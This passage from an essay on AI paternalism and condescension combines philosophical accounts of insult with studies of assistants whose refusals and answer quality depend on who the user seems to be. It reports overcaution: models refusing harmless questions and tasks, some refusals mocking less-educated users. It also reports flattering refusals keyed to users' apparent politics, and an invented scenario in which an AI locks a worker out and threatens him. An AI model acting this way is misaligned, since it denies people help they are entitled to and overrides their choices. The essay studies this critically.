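| Shiffrin | A motive: acting because it regards its own judgment as better | No insult from the agent | No insult from the agent | Insult, if a state that works like distrust produces the act |
| Quong | An aim of benefiting the person, and a negative belief about their abilities that motivates the act | No insult from the agent | No insult from the agent | Insult, if its states work like that aim and that belief |
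| Cornell | An act with a public meaning | Possible insult, if people can reasonably read a claim to know better into the act | Insult more likely, because the appearance supports that reading | As for apparent attitudes; the inner state adds nothing by itself |
| Fox | Concern for the person's own sake | Not paternalism, and no kindness to soften any insult | Not paternalism, and no kindness to soften any insult | Paternalism, with a softer insult, if a state works like concern |

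The entries in the last column rest on the substantial assumption that a functional attitude is close enough to a real one. "No insult from the agent" also doesn't rule out an insult from someone else. For example, Owen would express his opinion of Ruth by fitting the timer lock, whereas if she fitted it herself, it would show only that she had made a plan.

Cornell's account therefore depends on minds more than it first appears to. It requires a message that *someone* knows better, and, as Turner points out, people infer the message partly from what they reasonably believe about the actor's motives. If it became common knowledge that a certain assistant had no attitudes, its soothing remarks might come to express the company's view of its users, or nothing much. As long as people are unsure what assistants are, it will also be unclear what the assistants' remarks express.

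Judging an assistant's reply requires both the expressive and the motive-based account. The expressive account is better for deciding whether the wording and setting imply that the user can't cope, and anyone can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the model. The motive-based account is better for deciding whether anyone thinks the user can't cope, which affects how much the implication matters and who should answer for it. Only the motive-based account gives grounds for condemning an assistant that steers a user it distrusts without the user noticing. By these standards, a reply could be condescending even if nothing had judged the user.

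## What a humanlike persona adds to the message

If a reply can be condescending even though nothing has judged the user, the insult must come from the words and their setting. The setting is unusual in that the words seem to come from someone. A company could impose the same restriction without a character, so it helps to compare versions of a single refusal with more or less of a character.

### One refusal, four deliveries

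Suppose Ruth, who has no eating disorder, asks the earlier question about how many days a healthy adult can go without food, and runs into the company's rule against fasting advice. Depending on how the company built the product, she might see:

- an error code: "Request blocked (417)."
- a policy notice: "This service does not provide guidance on extended fasting."
- a first-person refusal: "I'm not comfortable answering that. I'd be worried about you."
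- a first-person refusal from an assistant that remembers her: "I'm not comfortable answering that. You told me last month that you skip dinner after bad days at work, and you sound low tonight."

Ruth loses the same information each time. The error code contains so little detail that she may take it for a fault. Li and colleagues describe a blocked request of this kind as in some ways a "maximally bare" refusal. The policy notice is about a topic and applies to everyone, so Ruth can think the rule is silly without taking it personally.

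Li and colleagues explain the difference using "face", linguists' term for the image of ourselves that we want others to accept. Any refusal threatens the other person's face a little, because it rejects what they expected and limits what they can do next. People often soften a refusal with an apology or an explanation, which does some damage to their own face, whereas a disapproving refusal damages the other person's instead. The error code contains neither an apology to Ruth nor disapproval of her.

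The word "I" probably matters less than it seems to, because it only supplies a speaker who could hold an opinion. "I'm unable to answer that question" implies nothing about Ruth. Expressed concern goes further, because worrying about someone implies that they are at risk, in this case from an ordinary fact. A remark like "You sound low tonight" states an opinion about the user directly.

Memory has a different effect. Ruth herself told the assistant that she skips dinner, but when it mentions this, she can no longer take comfort in thinking that everybody gets the same reply. Mentioning it could also make the concern more reasonable if she really does skip dinner and the habit is getting worse. If the memory is out of date, mentioning it makes things worse. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024), a thesis on how computer systems treat the people they address, suggests that an ignorant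 remark may seem more insulting when it comes from an agent that claims to know you.

These cues are common in real products. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) reports an audit of six chatbots in which one researcher held ten conversations with each. It describes personal names, stored memories, animations that imitate typing, and phrases such as "I'm here for you". In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food and were then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24% mentioned how well it understood their perspective. So one thing people look for in a humanlike chatbot is a sign that it has formed an impression of them.

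The four deliveries aren't a clean comparison, because the warmer ones also add content, such as the remark about skipped dinners, which would bother Ruth in a typed letter too. To isolate the effect of the persona, we have to keep the words the same. The words "Stop. Take a breath." on a waiting-room leaflet are meant for anyone who picks it up. If a pop-up window showed them just after Ruth typed a question, they would be directed at her, in response to something she did. A humanlike persona adds a speaker who seems to have read her question and drawn a conclusion about her.

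### How a refusal comes to express an opinion

The argument that a humanlike persona matters starts from the expressive account, on which an act expresses whatever a reasonable audience would take it to mean in its setting. Audiences generally take fluent, first-person speech addressed to them as the speaker's own view, and an assistant's refusals are written this way. A reasonable audience will therefore take "I'd be worried about you" to mean that someone doubts Ruth can be trusted with the answer, so on this account the refusal expresses that doubt. With the policy notice, the audience has no speaker to attribute such a doubt to.

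The argument is weakest where it infers how a reasonable audience would read such speech from how audiences do read it. In the survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the same people explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Many of them may have rated it as conscious to describe a pleasant conversation, without believing that it was. A reasonable audience might similarly treat the assistant's "I" as a convention, like the first person in a "please recycle me" label on a biscuit tin.

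A weaker form of the argument still seems to hold. Even people who doubt that assistants have minds can tell what a sentence would mean if a person said it, and the company chose to have its product say it. Whether that is enough for an insult depends on what happens when the user is sure that the assistant has no mind.

### The user who believes nobody is there

Suppose Ruth, a programmer, is convinced that language models have no opinions about anyone. She reads "I'd be worried about you" and believes nobody is worried.

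A user might compare the assistant to an actor. When Lady Macbeth calls her husband a coward, nobody in the audience takes offence. The philosopher Tom Roberts thinks that people often treat chatbots similarly, making believe that they are talking to someone (Neuroscience News covers his 2026 paper in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*). He adds that these fictions are unusual because they are interactive, have no author in the traditional sense, involve the user, and mix the imaginary with the real.

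Those differences weaken the comparison. If an actor stepped off the stage, told a woman in the audience that she looked too fragile for the second act, and had the ushers walk her out, she wouldn't be reassured to hear that he had been in character. He was talking about her, and she missed the second act. Ruth is also a real person, and she didn't get an answer. But the woman in the audience would complain to the theatre rather than to the character the actor was playing.

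A form letter is a closer match. Ruth's bank writes, "Dear Ruth, because we care about your financial wellbeing, we have lowered your overdraft limit." She knows that software filled in her name and that no one at the bank thought about her. She may still find the letter patronising, since the bank has decided what customers like her can handle and presented the decision as care. But because she knows how banks produce such letters, she blames the bank and sees herself as one of thousands, so she takes it much less personally. The refusal that mentions her dinners is harder to treat this way, because nobody else received it.

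An informed user's irritation with a chatbot is poor evidence that the chatbot expressed an opinion, because people can find a machine maddening without thinking it has a view of them. Alberts imagines a shopper named Sam, whose apps have been nagging her since she woke up. When a recorded voice at a self-checkout tells her not to forget her bag, she snaps "I KNOW!" and calls the machine a name, even though she knows it can't hear or understand her.

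So if Ruth keeps her conviction, she can treat the assistant's concern much as she treats the bank's. That conviction may be hard to keep during a conversation. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) kept diaries for about two weeks while talking to Replika, a companion app advertised as "the AI companion who cares". All three knew how language models work and didn't think the app meant anything by what it wrote. Yet when the chatbot failed to connect the conversation to a weight problem one of them had mentioned earlier, that researcher wondered whether it was being tactful. Another briefly wondered whether its enthusiasm for a dangerous idea was sarcasm. There were only three diarists, and the conversations took place in 2023, but the diarists knew more about the technology than most users do.

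People's beliefs about who is speaking affect how they respond. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot, and found the exchange more supportive, if the researchers had led them to think it was human. Dolan also notes that some people may prefer confiding in a machine because it feels free of social pressure. For them, an assistant that expresses worry loses some of that appeal.

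Ruth's private conviction doesn't settle the public meaning of the reply either. Suppose a foreign guest greets her with an obscenity that a prankster taught him as "good evening". She can see that he means no harm, but she still knows what the words mean. Similarly, she could call the assistant's reply condescending without thinking that anyone there looked down on her.

### A second speaker, or the makers' message repeated

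A pub landlord might teach a parrot to say "Easy now, love" to every woman who orders a second drink. Nobody would think the parrot has views about women and alcohol, and customers who mind would complain to the landlord. If an assistant is like the parrot, its persona only makes the company's opinion more noticeable, without adding a second one.

Several philosophers defend something close to this. They start from speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as asserting, promising or ordering. Someone who asserts that the bank is open on Sunday is answerable to the listener if it isn't. Chatbots don't seem able to take on such commitments. Philip Nickel called it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued that such systems perform speech acts as proxies for the engineers who designed them.

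Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts this view for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But Löhr thinks the view fails for a more advanced assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. Suppose it wrongly says that the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six. The manual warned that it would make mistakes while it learned, no engineer could have predicted this one, and Amazon can truthfully say that the product works as advertised. Nobody then answers for the false statement, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. We can either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first option.

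In Ruth's case, the company wrote the rule against fasting advice, so by this argument the refusal itself is the company's act in the same way as the chocolate order. "You sound low tonight" is more like the remark about the sun, because nobody at the company believed it or foresaw it. If the persona ever adds a second speaker, it does so in remarks like this one.

But Löhr also says that a company has to answer for a chatbot's racist or sexist remarks. Its staff may not have predicted the particular remarks, so lack of foresight can't always be an excuse. If releasing a product that can make racist remarks is enough to make the company answerable for them, the same should be true of condescending remarks, though less is at stake. The company can be answerable for a remark without having made it, just as a parent can take responsibility for a child's rudeness without having been rude. So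 Löhr may be right that nobody at the company made a condescending remark, but too quick to conclude that nobody has to answer for it.

The expressive account also doesn't need chatbots to perform speech acts. Owen expressed an opinion of Ruth by hiding the wine, before he said a word about it. Similarly, the company withholds an answer through the assistant, and people can ask what that act implies even if the accompanying words assert nothing. On the most sceptical view of chatbot speech, "I'd be worried about you" merely decorates the company's act, but decoration can affect how a reasonable person reads an act, as it does when a bank prints hearts on an overdraft letter.

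The parrot comparison leaves out one important change. The company thinks only that some of the people who ask about fasting are ill, but "I'd be worried about you" sounds like a claim about Ruth, which perhaps nobody at the company believes. "Amplifies" is the wrong word for this kind of message because the persona changes its meaning.

### Paternalism between friends

A friendly voice might also make the restriction easier to accept. People tolerate more from their friends, and many philosophers think paternalism is less wrong between people who are close. David Enoch thinks it would be much more objectionable for a distant colleague to hide his candy than for his wife to, since she has a special obligation to promote his wellbeing. Joseph Raz points out that trust involves relaxing our usual vigilance. If an assistant is warm, familiar and well informed about Ruth, perhaps she should show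 it some of the same tolerance.

In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner gives a reason to expect the reverse. Suppose an anonymous busybody posts a free ticket to a natural park through your door. In the accompanying letter, they explain that people in general don't appreciate nature, so they are sending tickets to random houses. You find this odd and give the ticket away. Now suppose they write instead that they know you, with enough detail to prove it, and that they have noticed you in particular don't appreciate nature and would like you to reconsider. Turner finds the second letter far more objectionable.

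Turner's explanation is that the second letter exposes you to the opinion of someone who knows you. This is unpleasant even if the opinion is correct, though Turner doesn't think it necessarily involves any deep failure of respect. A general law avoids the problem. As Turner puts it, "We cannot look the state in the eye." The law is like an obstacle in the landscape that we have to walk around but that doesn't carry anyone's view of us.

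The policy notice resembles the first letter, and the refusal that mentions Ruth's dinners resembles the second. This suggests that a company with a very large number of users has something like the state's advantage, but gives it up when it has a character deliver its rules as an acquaintance would. But Turner thinks state paternalism keeps its advantage only if citizens have reason to believe that their governors don't look down on them. Similarly, even an impersonal error code wouldn't reassure users if the company had a reputation for despising them.

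Turner agrees that friends can sometimes paternalise each other respectfully. Friends try to understand how we see ourselves, and they consider how we will react and how the friendship will be affected. They need to know a lot about us to do this, and an assistant's memory supplies that knowledge. But Turner thinks the relationship, rather than the knowledge, makes the paternalism respectful. Friendship also has a drawback, since it hurts to find out that a friend doesn't see us as we see ourselves.

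Bengtson and Midtgaard doubt that closeness justifies paternalism. They accept that we may have stronger reasons to help people close to us, but doctors, therapists and paramedics also have stronger reasons to help their patients, without being close to them. A stronger reason to help someone also doesn't make paternalism an acceptable way of helping. Closeness may even strengthen the duty to respect the other person's autonomy. They suggest that you might object more if your partner signed you up for a gym than if your doctor did. They leave open whether paternalism between intimates is worse than between strangers or just as wrong.

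Their description of intimate relationships is useful even if they are wrong about the licence. It sets three conditions: the parties shape each other's attitudes and behaviour over time, they care about each other, and neither is paid to look after the other. An assistant with memory meets part of the first condition. On the second, Monti and colleagues argue that reciprocity is "structurally impossible" with systems like Replika. That can be disputed, but an assistant's caring words would not be enough to disprove it. The third condition counts against any assistant that a company sells. After the app had repeatedly hinted at paid features, one of the Replika diarists wrote that "they really seem to want my money".

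Even if an assistant counted as a friend, Ruth might not be relying on a friend's licence to interfere. Bengtson and Midtgaard think people believe in that licence partly because intimates have often consented to each other's interference. An assistant can get consent without being a friend. If Ruth told it in January, "When I ask about skipping meals, talk me out of it", a reluctant answer in March would carry out her plan, and she would want it to remember her request. But mentioning that she skips dinner after bad days is not asking for protection. Owen made a similar mistake when he treated a remark about drinking less as permission to hide the bottle.

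### Experiments on humanlikeness

In the ideal experiment, a machine would impose the same restriction in the same words on every participant, and only how human it seemed would vary. Participants would say whether they felt judged, and by whom. Recent studies use parts of this design.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied how humanlike a chatbot was, without having it restrict users. In their second study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a language model, knowing it was one. Some got a version with a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and humanlike pauses, while others got a consistent and neutral one. Separately, the chatbot was either warm and inquisitive or factual and task-focused. People who got both humanlike settings rated it about 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of humanlikeness than people who got neither. So these cues modestly affect users even when they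 know they are talking to a machine. The effect on trust varied by country. For example, design choices that raised reported trust in Brazil could lower it in Japan. If that pattern extends to refusals, a persona might make them seem gentler or harsher depending on the country.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni that come closer to measuring resistance. People answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In a study of moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, participants preferred the humanlike voice but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to people's tendency to see machines as more objective than humans.

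The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that didn't cooperate. Participants paired with the humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those paired with the robotic agent stayed steady. This is some evidence that people hold bad treatment against a machine more when it seems human. In a final driving simulation, participants didn't consistently obey either kind of agent. Georgia Tech's summary doesn't include sample sizes or effect sizes, and betraying someone in a game isn't paternalism, so the results support the idea only loosely.

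Older research on customer service has found both benefits and drawbacks to humanlike agents. According to the review *AI Apology* (2024), people partly excuse a rejection from an AI agent because they presume it is less flexible than a human. They should excuse it less as the agent seems more able to make exceptions. In one study the review describes, an agent joked after a serious service failure, and people reacted worse to the joke when the agent was more humanlike. Other studies in the review found that humanlike agents made customers more willing to buy again. A persona may lead people to expect tact, which would help a tactful agent and hurt a tactless one.

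Any such experiment must also account for people's dislike of refusals that carry no judgment. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI system's replies over 18 interactions. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Explaining the refusals helped only when refusals were rare. Neither this study nor *Polite But Boring?* (2026) isolates the effect of humanlikeness. The first varied the explanations and the number of refusals, and the second varied a chatbot's tone when it questioned choices such as a salty meal.

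Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, comes closest to asking people about a machine that passes judgment on someone and then restricts them. Banks interviewed 28 non-specialists and showed them invented conversations with a chatbot. In one, an AI judges a worker's performance to be subpar. The worker asks for some leisure, and the AI disables everything except work functions for 48 hours so that the worker can meet a deadline. When the worker appeals to a right to rest, the AI threatens further restrictions and says, "Conformity to my plan is the only way forward."

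Twenty-one of the 28 called this bad behaviour, and the other seven had mixed or uncertain views. The most common complaint, with 31 mentions, was domination, which included acting like a director or a nanny. One participant compared the AI to a baby monitor with a stick. Another 19 mentions were about the AI assuming powers it shouldn't have, including "thinking it's better than the human". That last complaint, though made about a machine, is very close to what paternalism conveys on the expressive account.

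These reactions can't be attributed to the persona alone. A 48-hour lock is a severe restriction, the AI talks like a film villain, and Banks did not test a version in which a silent timer locked the same computer. Across the seven invented conversations, some participants also looked past the character and blamed the programmers, while others blamed the person for not walking away. Most of the people with mixed views about the lock wanted to know whether the worker had asked for it or a manager had approved it, questions that apply equally to a timer.

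## Testing whether treatment depends on who the user seems to be

The policy notice on fasting treated everyone alike. Researchers can test whether an assistant does too, without settling what an assistant is. They ask a model the same questions, change only what the user has said about themselves, and compare the accuracy of the answers, the number of refusals and the tone.

To test the San Francisco reply, researchers could put "I'm a 45-year-old surgeon" before the question in half the conversations and "I'm 19 and left school early" in the other half, then count how often the model tells each user that they are not broken. They would need many conversations because a model's replies vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same.

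### One exam, many biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from the science exam dataset SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They put a short first-person biography before each question, except in the control condition, and ran everything four times.

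The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. Among those in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, Sharon is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who speaks imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei also fixes old cars, in a Russian village, and speaks worse English than Anika. Other biographies described men and women from the United States, Iran and China, some PhD students and some with little education.

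Claude's accuracy depended most on the biography. It got 95.6% of the science questions right with no biography. In one comparison, the biographies differed in education but had the same hobbies and very similar wording. Claude scored 94.1% for the educated American and 91.7% for the less educated one, compared with 94.8% and 69.3% for the two Iranians. A tutor might reasonably use simpler words with someone who left school early, but that doesn't explain choosing the wrong answer.

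GPT-4 scored about 96% for all four of these users, though in a separate comparison it lost two or three points with less educated users from all three countries. Llama 3's results are harder to interpret because its science score fell from 88.7% to between 66% and 77% with any of the four biographies, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Perhaps the extra text alone made a small model less accurate.

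The refusals were even more concentrated. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused, averaged over both question sets.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

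Claude was the only model that refused any group much more often than the control, and it did so only when the user was both foreign and less educated. It did not refuse Jimmy, who was less educated but not foreign, much more often than the control.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. In one reply, Claude declined a technical question because it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", and added that it didn't want to mislead the user. The reply is both paternalistic and condescending, since Claude withheld an answer for the user's own good and gave their background as the reason.

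In another reply, to a question about how to beat inflation, Claude said it was speaking "in simple, broken English" and that people in "my village" don't worry about such things. It seems to have been speaking as the villager instead of to him. A network trained to continue text could make this mistake when a question directly follows a first-person biography. The reply is still a mocking caricature, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude would say to a real villager. Some of the sample replies labeled as condescending refusals also answer the question ("A bar graph, Alexei"), so the label may cover several kinds of reply.

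Some of the refusals look more like suspicion than paternalism. Claude declined questions about nuclear power and weapons from less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for others. Another refusal is hard to explain as a security measure: Claude declined to say when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the user's interest in fishing and folk music.

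### Refusals that follow the user's apparent politics

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, found that GPT-3.5's refusals depended on who seemed to be asking. They sent it more than 225,000 requests, using user biographies that ChatGPT had written. The model refused younger, female and Asian-American users more often when they asked for restricted information.

The model also refused more often to argue for political positions that the user would probably dislike. It turned down 76% of requests for conservative arguments from liberal users and 44% from conservative users. For liberal arguments, it turned down 40% of requests from liberal users and 68% from conservative users. Even the American football team a user supported made a difference, and the model tended to treat fans of teams with conservative fanbases as more conservative.

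These rates are high partly because Li, Chen and Saphra kept only requests that the model refused for some users and answered for others. The political results also suggest that unequal refusals don't always reflect a low opinion of the user. The model seems to have guessed what each user would want to hear, which is a kind of flattery. A liberal might still object to the guess, but the model wasn't treating liberals as less able to understand an argument.

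### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in the main experiment date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. More recent studies don't repeat that experiment exactly, but they suggest that models now rarely refuse ordinary questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical questions in nine languages and found refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's 3,600 responses and in none of Gemini 3 Flash's 3,600.

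The remaining differences are mostly in how much the answer contains. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worded 60 low-risk health questions in different ways, some with correct medical terms and some in vaguer everyday language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered all of them, but the everyday versions got less complete answers with fewer concrete next steps. The questions came without user biographies, so the models may have been responding to the question more than to the person. Still, someone who doesn't know the medical terms probably needs the next steps at least as much as someone who does.

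Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, came closer to the original design. They put 500 expert-level questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with and without a statement that the user had a disability. In one example, a user asked for help with a screen reader and then for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, a standard result in finance. The model left out all the equations, compared options to insurance and offered to explain the mathematics if the user wanted. It gave the full derivation when the user hadn't first asked about the screen reader. Blind people can use screen readers to read equations, so the user didn't need the simpler version.

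Upadhyay and colleagues' main score probably overstates the effect. It measures how much of the original answer is missing and can't go below zero, so even two ordinary answers to the same question would usually produce a positive score. Measures that could have shown a change in either direction give better evidence. The reading level fell by about 0.9 of a school grade, and human raters preferred the answer given without the disclosure in 82% of comparisons. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but only on prompts that had produced large effects in the other models. Those results show that the problem can occur in commercial models, but they don't measure how common it is.

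Some models still refuse harmless tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 harmless tasks to carry out with software tools. Each was the counterpart of a harmful task, which may be why some models refused so many. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% with no user biography, 38.1% with a bland biography about a project coordinator who likes films, and 46.0% when that biography also included "I have a mental health condition". Gemini 3 Flash refused about 1% or less throughout.

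More than half of the rise from 27.8% to 46.0% came from the bland biography rather than the mental health condition. The remaining eight points weren't statistically significant once Yildirim allowed for having tested eight models. An experiment of this kind therefore needs two controls, one with a bland biography and one with no biography. The 2024 result for Claude 3 Opus passes this check, since Claude refused educated users about as often as it refused the control.

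Simple statements of identity can also affect accuracy. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added one line to the prompt, such as "I am" followed by an identity. Llama 3.3's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8% between identities, although its internal representation of the facts stayed stable. That difference is much smaller than Claude 3 Opus's 26-point drop for one less educated Iranian user. Across the models tested, factual accuracy varied most with the user's level of education.

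### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model really refuses 3.6% of questions with no biography and 11% with Alexei's. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The standard formula for the number of questions in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

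where 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates. With 0.036 and 0.11, the answer is about 190 questions per group. The researcher should then expect around 7 refusals in one group and 21 in the other.

With only 50 questions per group, the expected numbers are about 2 in one group and 5 or 6 in the other, and the chance of detecting the difference falls to roughly 30%. The observed gap would also have to be around 10 percentage points to be significant, so any significant gap would be larger than the true one of 7.4 points.

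*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) used 50 mental health questions per condition, three times each, and every question got a substantive response. That is reassuring, but a true refusal rate of almost 6% could still produce no refusals in 50 questions. In one case in the LGBTQIA+ condition, the model comforted a mother but withheld practical guidance until she asked again. It did so in all three runs, so this probably wasn't random, but one question can't show whether the model does this often.

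Adding new questions reduces uncertainty more than repeating the same ones. Upadhyay and colleagues generated 65,000 pairs of answers, but nearly half the variation in their main score came from differences between the 500 questions, so they treated each question as a unit when calculating uncertainty. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,817 different questions, which is plenty for comparing Alexei's biography with no biography.

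They had far fewer biographies, though, and a claim about less educated foreigners in general depends on having enough of them. Asking more questions with Alexei's biography wouldn't show how the model treats other people from Russian villages. Claude got 69% of the science questions right for one less educated Iranian and about 80% for two others. Li, Chen and Saphra similarly found that refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly between sets of biographies describing the same ethnic group.

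### Coders and caricatures

Tone is harder to measure than accuracy because someone has to decide what counts as condescending. Poole-Dayan and colleagues coded the replies themselves and don't report hiding the users' biographies while they did so. A coder who knows that a reply went to Alexei may see condescension in a sentence that would seem friendly if it went to Sharon. Such bias is unlikely to explain a gap between 43.7% and less than 1%, especially since some replies were in mock dialect, but it could inflate the higher figure. In Yildirim's study, the model that graded the results didn't see the biographies. Hiding them is harder when a reply mentions the user's village, although researchers could remove such details before coding.

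The biographies may be a bigger problem, because few real people introduce themselves the way Jimmy and Alexei do. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write about someone "very uneducated", and they acknowledged in the 2024 version of their paper that the caricatures may exaggerate the results. The later version reports no systematic difference between biographies written by people and by a model, but the human-written ones were all based on PhD students, so the comparison can't show whether a realistic account of someone with little schooling would have the same effect as Alexei's.

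In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a factual question to the end of real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose demographic details were known. Llama 3 70B responded differently to Black and White users on a little under half of the medical questions, and was more likely overall to advise Black users than White users to seek medical attention.

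The method is more realistic but less controlled, because people from different groups may talk about different subjects. Kearney and colleagues also chose medical questions on which the model was especially uncertain, and they measured shifts in the probability of "yes" or "no", which may not change the answer a user sees.

Small changes in the wording of a request can affect whether replies differ by name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared replies to users with different names, and in one example, changing "5" to "some" in the request removed the difference between the replies for two names. It also notes that researchers can't replay a whole chat under another name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

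Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models and concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of identity on refusals, because the choice of model and task mattered more. They assigned the identities to the model instead of the user, so their result doesn't directly show how models treat different users. But it is a good reason to distrust any finding based on a single task.

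### Rival explanations for the same refusal

A well-run version of this test can show that a model treats people unequally. There is strong evidence that Claude 3 Opus does, at least for the biographies in the experiment. Unequal treatment can be unfair whatever causes it, since Alexei didn't get an answer that Sharon got. But the test doesn't show why Claude refused him.

Claude may have estimated that he wouldn't understand the answer, or it may have imitated his voice and pretended not to know. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to withhold information when they risk misleading someone. For mental health disclosures, Yildirim mentions that certain words may trigger a safety filter or that the biography may distract the model from its instructions. Only the first of these five explanations clearly involves a low estimate of the user's ability.

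More experiments could rule out some of these explanations. If Claude stopped refusing when Alexei's biography was written in standard English but still described the same lack of schooling, his dialect would be the likely cause. Yildirim tried something similar by replacing the mental health condition with a physical disability or a chronic illness. These didn't consistently have the same effect, which counts against the idea that any mention of health makes a model cautious. But a filter triggered by the words "mental health" could still produce the same refusals as a model that infers the user is fragile.

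Equal treatment wouldn't rule out condescension either. If an assistant talked down to every user in the same way, the biography test would find no difference.

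## Looking inside the model for a picture of the user

Claude's replies to Alexei can't show on their own whether it had a low estimate of what he could understand. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for the estimate itself. The information that a model infers about the user and holds in its internal activity during a conversation is called a *user model*. Researchers check whether the model forms one and whether it changes the reply.

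### How probes and steering work

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, and the model uses these lists to compute the next token. Nobody assigned a meaning to any single number, so a researcher can't just look up the one for the user's age.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these numbers. To build one for education, a researcher would:

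1. collect conversations with users whose education is on record
2. run the model on each conversation and save the numbers at one layer and one token
3. find a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high for graduates and low for everyone else
4. test the weights on conversations left out of step 3.

With $x$ for the saved numbers and $\theta$ for the weights, the probe's estimate that the user is a graduate is

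$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Real models have thousands of numbers per token, but suppose there were only two, with $x = (2, -1)$ and $\theta = (1.5, 0.5)$. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of about 0.92.

Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might infer the user's education itself, while a weighted sum can do little more than read off information already in the model. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may never use it.

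Steering tests for use. While the model writes its reply, the researcher adds a chosen direction $v$, with length 1, to its internal activity at some strength $N$:

$$x' = x + N v$$

In the example, moving the activations two units against the direction of the weights lowers the weighted sum from 2.5 to about −0.7 and the probe's estimate from 0.92 to 0.34. That drop follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about the model. A change in the model's answer to the same question would be evidence. Researchers have also steered models along directions for emotions, so the method isn't specific to facts about users.

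### Four attributes and a dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open-weight chatbot model from Meta. They probed for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real chats labelled with these attributes, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write conversations between an assistant and an invented user. In a typical prompt, they specified that the user was male and asked for the conversation to reflect this. This gave them 2,400 to 4,500 conversations per attribute.

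The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a *reading probe*, they added an unfinished sentence in the assistant's voice to the end of the conversation, such as "I think the education of this user is", and saved the model's internal activity at the sentence's last token. For a *control probe*, they saved the activity at the end of the user's last message, when the model is about to answer. They then used each probe's weights to steer the model.

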